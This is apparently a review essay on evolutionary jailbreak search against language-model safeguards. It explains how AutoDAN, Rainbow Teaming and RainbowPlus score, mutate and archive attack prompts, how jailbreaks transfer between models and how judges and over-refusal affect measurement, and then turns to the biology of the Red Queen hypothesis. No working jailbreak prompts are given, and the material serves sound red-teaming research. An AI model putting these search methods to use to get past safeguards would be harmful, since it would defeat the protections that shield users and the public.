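# Co-evolutionary arms races between evolutionary jailbreak search and model safeguards

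## Jailbreaks, safeguards and evolutionary search

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as assistants try to stop them from producing certain output, such as instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past those restrictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the user typing the prompt. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but programs now search for them too. One family of these programs uses a method borrowed from biological evolution. Each program keeps a stock of prompts, varies them, scores each one by how the model responds, and makes new prompts from those that score well. Developers can then retrain their models on the jailbreaks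 it finds. The result looks like an arms race, and may be co-evolution in the biologist's sense, in which each side changes in response to changes in the other.

### Safeguards and over-refusal

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from producing disallowed output. An attack search targets the model together with its safeguards. Safeguards come in three main kinds.

Safety training alters the model itself. Developers first train a model to predict text from the internet, so it can produce much of what the internet contains. They then train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, so that it is likely to refuse harmful requests. A system prompt takes much less work, since the developer only has to place written instructions ahead of whatever the user types. Its weakness is that the model receives both in a single stream, and NIST traces many of the security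 problems of language models to this design. The remaining safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the prompt, the answer or both and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful.

Developers increasingly stack these layers, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. But the layers may not fail independently. NIST warns that a classifier built from a language model may share blind spots with the model it guards.

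Any defender could stop every attack by refusing every request, but the product would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is therefore a real drawback. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use in practice. The newer system screens every exchange with a classifier that needs very little compute, passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

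Defenders sometimes accept many more false alarms for a while. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and these fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. Defenders, unlike attackers, have to worry about blocking harmless users. They can always reduce false alarms by letting more attacks through, so the valuable improvement is a classifier that better distinguishes attacks from harmless questions.

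### Counting successes

The usual measure of the contest is the attack success rate. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, compute it in the obvious way, as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. But many studies count harmful requests instead, and call a request a success if any one of several attempts at it worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far apart the two can be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

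1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* = 10%, at least one of ten tries against the same safeguard will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one scored 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the established method had only one. With a 1% chance per try, at least one of 392 tries would succeed about 98% of the time.

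Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula usually gives too high a value. The table compares it with measurements of prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for the two mid-2026 models come from a different benchmark, reported in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, so only the last two rows can be used to compare models.

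| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3% |

The gap probably exists because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten always gets through and the other nine never do. The success rate for a single attempt is again 10%, but it stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. So a success rate means little without the number of attempts, and the rate for many attempts can't be reliably inferred from the rate for one.

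Someone or something also has to decide what a success is. This is the judge: a person, a classifier or, most often, another language model that reads the target's answer. Judges make mistakes. For their Rainbow Teaming attack search, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, checked 100 prompts and responses and found that two people agreed on 83% of them, while people and model judges agreed on 78 to 81%. If the true success rate is *α*, the rate that a study can expect to measure is

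(share of real successes the judge catches) × *α* + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two equally vulnerable models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge makes more false alarms than misses on one model and more misses than false alarms on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated attempts. Against a perfect safeguard, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has about a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts. Judge errors matter more for an evolutionary search than for a one-off test, because the search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes.

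The list of requests can be faulty too. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes ten about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten would clearly break the provider's policy.

### A genetic algorithm

Evolutionary computation is a large class of algorithms inspired by biological evolution, and the genetic algorithm is the classic example. It suits problems where one can score a candidate solution but has no formula for improving it. A small packing problem illustrates the steps. A hiker can carry ten kilograms and has six items to choose from, each worth some number of points.

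| | Tent | Stove | Water | Rope | Camera | Book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight (kg) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Points | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

There are only 64 possible rucksacks, so a patient person could check them all. Nobody can do that with prompts.

The algorithm starts with a handful of random candidates, called the population. Suppose they are tent and stove; water, rope and camera; rope, camera and book; and stove and book. It then computes each candidate's fitness, the score used to choose which candidates to keep and vary. Here fitness is the sum of the items' points, and the algorithm discards any overweight rucksack, so the four score 16, 14, 6 and 7.

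The next step is selection, in which the algorithm picks parents, favouring those with high fitness. In this run it takes the top two, which score 16 and 14. Crossover then builds a child that copies the first parent's choices for the first four items in the table and the second parent's choices for the last two. The child contains the tent, stove and camera, which weigh nine kilograms and score 18, more than either parent. Mutation then makes a random change, in this case adding the book, which brings the weight to exactly ten kilograms and the score to 19. The child replaces a weaker candidate in the population, and the cycle starts again.

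At 19 points, no single mutation helps, because adding any item makes the rucksack too heavy and removing any item lowers the score. A rucksack with the tent, water and camera would score 21, but to get there one item at a time, the hiker has to take out both the stove and the book, which drops the score to 12, before the water will fit. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe this as the notorious difficulty of such searches: the way to a better solution can lead through worse ones, and an algorithm that favours high scorers tends to settle early on one or a few good solutions and then stop improving.

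### MAP-Elites

Their remedy was quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds instead of a single winner. MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is the standard algorithm for this. The user chooses a descriptor, which is one or more features that define a candidate's kind. The descriptor's possible values form a grid called the archive, and each cell holds the best candidate of its kind, called the elite.

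In the rucksack example, let the descriptor be the number of items. The same four starting candidates go into the archive, two with two items and two with three. Each cell keeps only its best candidate, so tent and stove (16) takes the two-item cell and water, rope and camera (14) takes the three-item cell. The algorithm then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a varied copy of its elite, and computes the copy's descriptor and fitness. Under the replacement rule, the copy enters the cell for its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant, which it replaces.

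Suppose the first copy drops the stove and leaves only the tent. It scores 10, well below its parent, and a search that kept only top scorers would discard it. But the one-item cell is empty, so it stays. Later the algorithm happens to pick that cell and adds water. Tent and water score 19 and displace tent and stove from the two-item cell. A further mutation adds the camera, and the 21-point rucksack takes over the three-item cell. Each step changed a single item, and the route went through a candidate worth 10. If the search runs for long enough, the archive ends up like this:

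| Items | Elite | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tent | 10 |
| 2 | Tent, water | 19 |
| 3 | Tent, water, camera | 21 |
| 4 | Stove, water, rope, camera | 20 |
| 5 or 6 | Empty: even the lightest five weigh 11 kg | – |

The hiker gets the best rucksack and also sees what is possible at each size, including a four-item alternative that is almost as good without the tent.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many fitness evaluations to fill its cells. Evaluating a candidate by adding up points takes almost no computation, but when the candidates are prompts, each evaluation requires an answer from the target and a verdict from the judge.

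### When a language model makes the mutations

Random changes work tolerably on a list of six items but very badly on text or computer code, where most of them produce nonsense. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with a language model that had learned from the edits programmers make to their code. They tested both methods by planting up to five bugs in a short program and checking whether a single mutation could fix it. Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially with each extra bug, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The language model could still fix all five at once. Combined with MAP-Elites, it produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots from one mediocre example.

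Selection and the archive can stay the same when a language model does the mutation, but each step can be larger and more sensible. A language model given the hiker's 19-point packing list could propose swapping the stove and the book for water at once, because it was trained on a good deal of text about hiking. A language model can also do crossover. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes an algorithm whose evolutionary operators all use a prompted language model.

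But a language model also tends to produce the same few programs repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs in chains of 300 steps and accepted every valid result, so that selection played no part. The typical chain visited about 10 different program structures, against 143 for a classical random operator, and some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs. The count varied widely with the wording of the instruction and the model. One wording averaged 140 structures and another, equally innocuous, averaged 1.7. Of the seven models, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225 structures, while Claude Sonnet 4 never left the first one in some runs.

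These were programs in a tiny artificial language, and prompts in ordinary English may behave differently. Still, the result is directly relevant to arms races. If an attack search keeps returning to old forms, the opponent may have dropped an old defence, or the mutator may simply tend to produce those forms, even with no opponent.

### An opponent that sets the score

So far the points have stayed fixed. Suppose a rival now watches which rucksacks win and cuts the tent from 10 points to 4. The 21-point rucksack falls to 15, and the best one in the archive is now the four-item alternative, still worth 20. The archive still lists the old winner at 21 until someone scores it again. The hiker switches to the four-item rucksack, the rival reduces the points for water, and the cycle continues.

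Jailbreak searches such as AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm, and Rainbow Teaming, which builds on MAP-Elites, face a changed opponent whenever a developer retrains the safeguards on their results. People who work on attacks and defences take it for granted that each side responds to the other. Cunningham and colleagues remark that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, and Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks that work across many requests, says that attackers and defenders co-evolve. Biologists define co-evolution more strictly, and their Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep changing merely to hold their place against others that change too. When an evolutionary search's fitness depends on an opponent that also adapts, does the search improve, cycle through earlier strategies, or only keep pace?

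## Attack search that is scored by the safeguard it attacks

A jailbreak search sends each candidate prompt to the target and scores its fitness from the response. The safeguard is therefore part of the fitness function, and retraining it changes the score of every prompt the attacker has collected. The two founding designs, AutoDAN (2023) and Rainbow Teaming (2024), involve the safeguard at different points in the search. Both were tested mostly on small open models that are now obsolete, so their success rates are out of date, but later searches still build on their designs.

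### AutoDAN: the probability of compliance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Safety training works by shifting these probabilities, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, read them off directly. They fix a short opening that a compliant answer would have, and score each prompt by how likely the target is to begin that way. If the opening consists of the tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, and *J* is the prompt together with the harmful request, the fitness is

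*S*(*J*) = log *P*(*r*₁ | *J*) + log *P*(*r*₂ | *J*, *r*₁) + … + log *P*(*r*ₖ | *J*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁).

This is the natural logarithm of the probability of the whole opening, calculated from the probability the target model assigns to each token. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the fitness is −1.02. If the developer then retrains the target and the probability of the first token drops to 0.01, the product for the same prompt falls to 0.0072 and the fitness to −4.93.

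Scoring probabilities lets the search rank prompts even when the target refuses them all. A prompt that raises the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand will still be refused nearly every time, but its fitness rises by 6.9, so the search can improve its prompts long before one succeeds. But the attacker has to see the target's probabilities, which in practice requires a copy of the model. A compliant opening also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues noticed that targets sometimes went off topic or added warnings, so they counted successes in two other ways, by the absence of stock refusal phrases and by a language model's judgment. The two success rates were 98% and 92% against Vicuna, a lightly safeguarded open model, and 61% and 66% against Meta's more heavily safety-trained Llama 2.

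AutoDAN selects in two ways. Elitism copies the best-scoring share of the population unchanged into the next generation, which ensures that the top score never falls. The algorithm then draws parents for the remaining places by a softmax rule, under which prompt *i* has the probability

*e*^*S*ᵢ / (sum of *e*^*S* over the prompts in the draw).

Since *S* is the logarithm of a probability, *e*^*S* is that probability. A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is therefore proportional to the probability that the target opens its reply compliantly. If that probability is 6%, 3% and 1% for three prompts, they get 60%, 30% and 10% of the draws.

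Elitism's guarantee holds only while the target stays the same, because the best prompt against the old model may rank near the bottom against a retrained one. AutoDAN rescores the whole population in every generation, so its scores would at least reflect the change quickly.

The algorithm searches for new prompts at two levels. At the sentence level, it swaps sentences between prompts and has a language model reword some of the results. At the word level, it scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then spreads the better words through the population. Liu and colleagues found that the sentence level alone stopped improving, while both levels together kept improving. Adding the word level raised success on Llama 2 modestly, from 56% to 61%. Starting from variants of a handwritten jailbreak made more difference, raising success from 27% to 42% in a simpler version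 of the algorithm.

AutoDAN's fitness score depends only on the target model, so it doesn't reflect whether a separate classifier would block a prompt. Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN against a simple classifier, a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. With the filter added to Llama 2, the success rate of GCG, an earlier attack search whose prompts are mostly gibberish, fell from 45% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 61%. AutoDAN's prompts got through because its way of varying them happens to produce readable text, even though the filter played no part in the scoring.

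### Rainbow Teaming: winning a comparison

Rainbow Teaming needs only the target's answers, so it can also run against models whose weights are private. It uses three language models: a mutator that writes new prompts, the target, and a judge. Its archive is a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack and holds up to 100 prompts.

1. The search picks a prompt at random from the archive and a different cell as its destination. It favours destinations whose present prompts work badly.
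2. The mutator rewrites the prompt to suit the destination.
3. The search discards the new prompt if it is too similar to its parent.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. The judge compares this answer with the one that the destination's present prompt received, and decides which is more harmful. The prompt behind the more harmful answer gets the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues choose a new candidate's cell before generating it, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites determines the cell afterwards. Choosing first avoids the need for an unreliable classifier, stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories, and directs effort to the weak parts of the grid. But a cell's label then describes what the mutator was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote.

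The judge reads only the two answers and ignores the prompts. A prompt is therefore exactly as fit as the answer it draws from the target, and anything that alters the answers alters the fitness. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against the small version of Llama 2 with and without a system prompt that stresses safety. With GPT-4 counting successes, the instructions cut the final success rate from 92% to 51%. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier, counting, they cut it from 95% to 74%. (Meta had already withdrawn these instructions because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.)

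The archive stores each prompt's answer, and the judge compares each new prompt's answer with the stored one. This saves effort against a fixed target. If the target changed during the search, as it would in an arms race, new prompts would have to beat answers that the current model might never give, and the archive would keep prompts that no longer work, a problem AutoDAN doesn't have.

### Preference against absolute scores

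Samvelyan and colleagues prefer to have the judge compare two answers rather than grade each one, because language models agree better with people when they compare. They think this is especially important when a search can exploit the judge's mistakes. They also point out that once a prompt has the maximum score on a fixed scale, no other prompt can beat it, and the cell stops changing.

They tested the version with comparisons against a variant that replaced a prompt whenever Llama Guard gave the new answer a higher probability of being unsafe. The variant had more successes than the original when Llama Guard judged the answers but fewer when GPT-4 did, so some of its gains probably came from Llama Guard's errors. The variant's scores also reached the top of the scale quickly, after which it made few updates, while the version with comparisons kept replacing prompts after filling the archive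 with successful ones.

However, the experiment changed both the judge model and the scoring method. One version used a large general model to compare answers, and the other used a specialised classifier to score them. The result is good evidence that a search overfits to its judge, but much weaker evidence that absolute scoring causes the overfitting.

Later work on judges weakens the case for comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, to the losing answer of a pair. This flipped about 35% of verdicts in direct comparisons but only 9% under absolute scoring. When two answers were of equal quality, judges gave them the same score in 85 to 93% of cases under absolute scoring, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Similarly, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models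 gave answers nearly the same scores on average, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when they had to choose, and often picked differently on a repeat.

These answers were not harmful, and it is much easier to tell a refusal from a page of dangerous instructions than to judge a difference in tone. I therefore expect little trouble early in a search, when most comparisons are of the easier kind, but more should come later, when every cell holds a working prompt and the judge has to choose between near equals. If 20 challengers in a row are exactly as good as the prompts they face, a judge that picks at random will install about ten of them without any progress. Rainbow Teaming's judge votes several times and sees the answers in both orders, which counters a bias towards the first or second position, but it still has to name a winner. The continuing updates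 that Samvelyan and colleagues observed may therefore be partly improvement and partly drift.

According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), comparisons agree with people better than absolute scores do, as Samvelyan and colleagues hoped, and are harder to fool with adversarial answers. But comparisons can also be intransitive, meaning a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A cell could then cycle among three prompts, so the judge, like the mutator, can cause cycling even when the target stays the same.

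### What the archive contributes

A prompt that works in one category of harm may need only small changes to work in another. Samvelyan and colleagues call such prompts stepping stones, and they tested the idea with two reduced versions of their search. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other reused earlier prompts but never moved them between cells. The full method beat both against Llama 2. In a harmless variant that searches for trivia questions the target gets wrong, reusing earlier questions raised average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and the share of filled cells from 90% to 97%.

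Stepping stones can also make all the cells look alike, because the categories overlap and a strong prompt can spread across the grid with minor edits. The similarity check in step 3 is meant to prevent this, and it discards about a quarter of the new prompts. Removing the check raised the share of the archive's prompts that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the overlap in wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repetitive text compresses more, and a standard compression program could shrink the unfiltered archive to about a sixth of its size but the filtered one only to about a third.

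The filter lowers the attack success rate, but against a safeguard that adapts it is probably worth far more than seven points, because a single repair may stop all 100 variants of one prompt.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which searches for a jailbreak for one request at a time. Both methods used the same mutator on 100 harmful requests, and Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts to PAIR's 2,000. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming got past the safeguard for 41 requests and PAIR for 11. Rainbow Teaming still did better under a stricter classifier, but both methods succeeded far less often, for 7 requests and 1 respectively.

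### What carries over to another safeguard

A prompt transfers if it was evolved against one model and also works on another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the final archive for each of four target models on the other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded in at least one of four attempts, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Search ran against | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
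| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, prompts keep about half of their success rate when used against another model, but the share ranges from 1% to 93%. Prompts bred against the two Llama models, the safer ones, succeed in 64 to 82% of cases against Mistral and Vicuna, while prompts bred against Mistral and Vicuna succeed in 1 to 16% of cases against the Llama models. AutoDAN selects prompts quite differently but shows the same pattern. Prompts that Liu and colleagues bred against Llama 2 worked about 73% of the time on two weaker models, and prompts bred against the weaker models worked about 6% of the time on Llama 2.

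This is probably because a weak safeguard lets so many prompts through that one can get the highest fitness score without any of the properties it would need to get past a stronger safeguard.

Neither of the two Llama models is simply a harder version of the other. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 lose over a third of their success on Llama 3, and prompts evolved against Llama 3 lose more than half on Llama 2. If the safeguards differed only in difficulty, prompts that beat the harder one would also beat the easier one. Each search must therefore have selected some properties that help against safeguards in general and some that help only against its own target.

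A shared base model also doesn't reliably predict whether prompts will transfer. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version come from the same base model, but Vicuna's prompts work 93% of the time on the unrelated Mistral and 3% of the time on Llama 2. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied transfer more systematically, with 20 open models and over 10,000 adversarial prompts. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked better on the original model, and if the two models had more similar internal representations of ordinary, harmless text. Every very similar pair of models shared more than a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many.

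The table, in which the attacker keeps half, does not reliably predict what happens when a developer updates a safeguard, because Llama 3's developers did not design it to stop the particular prompts in Llama 2's archive. When a developer retrains a model on the prompts an attacker found, the new version may be almost identical to the old one except where those prompts worked. Much less may then carry over than between two unrelated models, even though the similarity between the versions would suggest the opposite.

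Defenders might also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks for large models also work on small ones. If they do, a developer could run each incoming prompt on a small model first and check whether the answer is harmful. This safeguard would help most against the general part of an attack.

### One best prompt or a reserve

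AutoDAN returns the best prompt it has found for a request. All the prompts in its population descend from the same handwritten original, and selection keeps favouring whichever kind the target currently handles worst. Rainbow Teaming's archive could serve as a reserve when a safeguard changes. Prompts in some cells would stop working, and those that still worked would become parents of new prompts for the emptied cells.

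This advantage is plausible, but the two founding papers do not measure it. A direct test would change the safeguard and compare how long a search for a single winner and a search with an archive took to recover, giving each the same number of queries. The archived prompts would also have to differ in which repairs stop them, because two prompts with different labels provide no extra reserve if the same repair stops both.

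RainbowPlus, by Dang and colleagues, stores many prompts in each cell instead of one, and adds any new prompt whose score passes a threshold without removing the others. Comparing ten new prompts with 50 stored ones would take 500 comparisons, so RainbowPlus goes back to an absolute score, the probability that the judge labels the answer unsafe, which takes only ten evaluations. The ceiling problem also mostly disappears, because a new prompt has to pass the threshold but doesn't have to beat a perfect score. In attacks on one open model, the archive grew to about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Taking only the best prompt from each cell, 96% succeeded, compared with 54% in Dang and colleagues' run of Rainbow Teaming.

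Those percentages may be too high, because the search used a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 as its judge and a larger version of the same classifier counted the successes. If the two versions share blind spots, a search that exploits them will look better than it is, and Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment suggests that searches do exploit them.

The results also depended heavily on the target. A second test counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the prompts derived from that request worked. RainbowPlus's success rate on this test averaged 94% across ten open models, but was only 29% on GPT-4o mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 nano. A rival method reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 nano. In the same comparison, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 2 was 0.5%. Liu and colleagues had measured 61% for AutoDAN against Llama 2, but with different requests and judges and no system prompt. They report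 that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a strong system prompt.

Other successors have changed what the search keeps. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several attacker models, each specialising in some styles of attack, and uses the archive as a store of training examples. It specifies a category of harm and a style before each attempt, then rewards the attacker with the product of three probabilities: that the answer is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested category, and that the prompt has the requested style. An answer that is 90% likely to be unsafe earns only 0.36 if the other two probabilities are 50% and 80%. The attacker is therefore trained to match the requested category and style, which Rainbow Teaming leaves to the mutator. The attacker models also retain some of what the search has learned, so they can write new prompts when the safeguard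 changes and the search doesn't depend entirely on the old ones.

Fixed categories also have a weakness, because somebody has to think of them in advance. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) argues for dividing the population into species to stop it converging on one kind of attack. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts with similar text into species. Wang and colleagues object to measuring similarity by text, because prompts with very different wording may still use the same approach. I think both sides have a point, but for an arms race it would be more useful to define diversity by the defender's response, counting two attacks as different if training against one leaves the other working, which none of these designs does.

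What the judge evaluates has also changed. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the archive to agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its judge checks whether the agent's actions achieved the harmful goal, so an attack does not count as a success if the agent agrees to the request but never carries it out.

In all these searches, the safeguard stays fixed while the attacks evolve, but developers do respond to the results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming was used both to test and to improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

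## The Red Queen hypothesis and the test for co-evolution

If a developer retrains a model on the jailbreaks that a search has found, and someone then searches again, both sides have changed. This may not be co-evolution, because each side might have changed in much the same way without the other. Biologists face the same problem with hosts and parasites. Their experiments, which build on a theory first developed from fossil evidence, provide most of what we need to test for co-evolution between jailbreak searches and safeguards.

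### Constant extinction

The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen once expected species to age, becoming more likely to die out the longer they existed. Zliobaite (2017), in *do species age*, recounts Van Valen's surprise at finding that, among species with similar ways of life, old and young ones had about the same chance of going extinct.

Van Valen's 1973 paper used the lifespans of about 25,000 groups of organisms. For each large group, he counted how many of its families or genera had survived to successive ages and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. If the risk of extinction is the same at every age, the points form a straight line, and in most of his graphs they did. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* gives the example of brachiopods, sea animals with shells like a clam's. Of the extinct brachiopod families, 180 lasted at least 10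 million years and four lasted more than 250 million.

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the number of survivors at age *t* as

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ *e*^(−*μt*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *μ* is the risk of extinction per million years. Half of them disappear every (ln 2)/*μ* million years. A fall from 180 families to four in 240 million years corresponds to a risk of about 1.6% per million years and a half-life of about 44 million years. A brachiopod family that was already 200 million years old would therefore have had the same even chance of lasting another 44 million years as a new one.

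Extinction risk differed between groups; early trilobites, for example, died out about twice as fast as late ones. But within a group the risk stayed roughly constant. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) explains why this is odd. The worst-adapted species should die out first, leaving better-adapted survivors, so the risk should fall with age. Since it didn't, something had to be cancelling the improvement.

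Van Valen answered that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are improving too. He assumed that evolution is zero-sum, so any gain for one species is a loss for others. Each species' surroundings then get worse at a roughly constant average rate, and adaptation only makes up for the loss. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, so Van Valen founded his own journal and published it there.

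The hypothesis allows for progress. An antelope may run faster than its ancestors and still be just as likely to be eaten if lions have also become faster. A constant attack success rate could likewise mean that attacks and safeguards have both improved a great deal, or that neither has changed.

Later evidence has weakened the law of constant extinction. In 1979, Van Valen still maintained in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that the law held, within observed error, for all or almost all ecologically similar groups with available data. But *The Red Queen Revisited* found that extinction risk depended on age among young marine genera, even after accounting for each genus's number of species and geographic range. Age made no difference among older genera. According to PaleoSynthesis' *Age-dependent extinction*, such effects are widespread in the fossil record and usually strongest among young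 species. Nautilus reported in *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species’ Extinction?* (2025) that researchers in Zurich, using 20,000 fossils, had also rejected the law for sharks and rays.

The explanation has problems of its own. Kitchell and Hoffman point out that it rests on the zero-sum assumption, and Digital Atlas of Ancient Life argues that one species rarely drives another to extinction. Lions and hyenas have lived together in Africa for about three million years, often violently, and neither has changed much in form. Even a perfectly constant extinction risk wouldn't show that rivals were responsible, because droughts and cold spells at a steady average rate could also produce it. *Do species age?* even calls the Red Queen a metaphor rather than a hypothesis.

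The mechanism Van Valen proposed is therefore the useful part of his argument for studying arms races, and researchers can test it directly in organisms that evolve quickly.

### Escalation, fluctuation and the Court Jester

Van Valen's hypothesis was about whole communities of species. Communities are hard to model, so most later studies deal with pairs of species (*Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution*). Hosts and parasites became the standard pair, partly because their coevolution might explain why species reproduce sexually. A host that reproduces sexually has varied offspring, and some of them may resist the parasites that infected their parents.

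Two different processes can keep such a pair changing. In an escalating arms race, each side accumulates improvements that are useful against opponents in general. Hosts come to resist more kinds of parasite, and parasites come to infect more kinds of host. A late parasite would then infect almost any host better than an early one would.

Fluctuating selection instead favours rare types. Suppose there are two types of host and two types of parasite, and each parasite can infect only the matching host. If 80% of the hosts are type 1, a type 1 parasite can infect four of every five hosts it meets and a type 2 parasite only one, so type 1 parasites spread. Most infections then fall on type 1 hosts, so type 2 hosts leave more offspring each. Once type 2 hosts are common, type 2 parasites gain the advantage, and the trend later reverses. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection,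 because a type's fitness falls as it becomes common. It keeps both populations changing without lasting improvement in either.

Biologists disagree about which of these to call Red Queen dynamics. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* reserves the term for fluctuation and contrasts it with an arms race. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, include both and argue that different modes often operate at the same time. Their broader sense is more useful for jailbreaks because it doesn't assume which pattern the contest will follow. In that sense, Red Queen dynamics are continual change on both sides that leaves their relative standing roughly the same.

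Change can also come from outside the pair. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky's Court Jester hypothesis holds that species evolve, split and die out mainly in response to changes in the physical environment, such as shifts in climate. Solé describes a compromise in which interactions between species dominate over short periods, and climate and geology have more influence over long ones.

Safeguards, like species in the Court Jester hypothesis, also change in response to pressures other than their opponents. Over-refusal led Meta to withdraw Llama 2's safety instructions and Anthropic to retrain its biology classifier, and both decisions changed the defenses an attacker would face. An old jailbreak might start working again after such a change, and a researcher who saw only the success rates might wrongly conclude that the attackers had adapted.

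### Testing against the past and the future

Tests between current opponents are a poor way to detect co-evolution. If the host matches each new adaptation in the parasite with one of its own, the share of infected hosts hardly changes, as *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains. Researchers can instead run a time-shift experiment, in which they take one side from a single point in time and test it against opponents from its past, present and future. This is possible with microbes because many survive freezing. A laboratory can freeze some bacteria in March, let the bacteria and viruses evolve together until June, and then expose the March bacteria to the June viruses.

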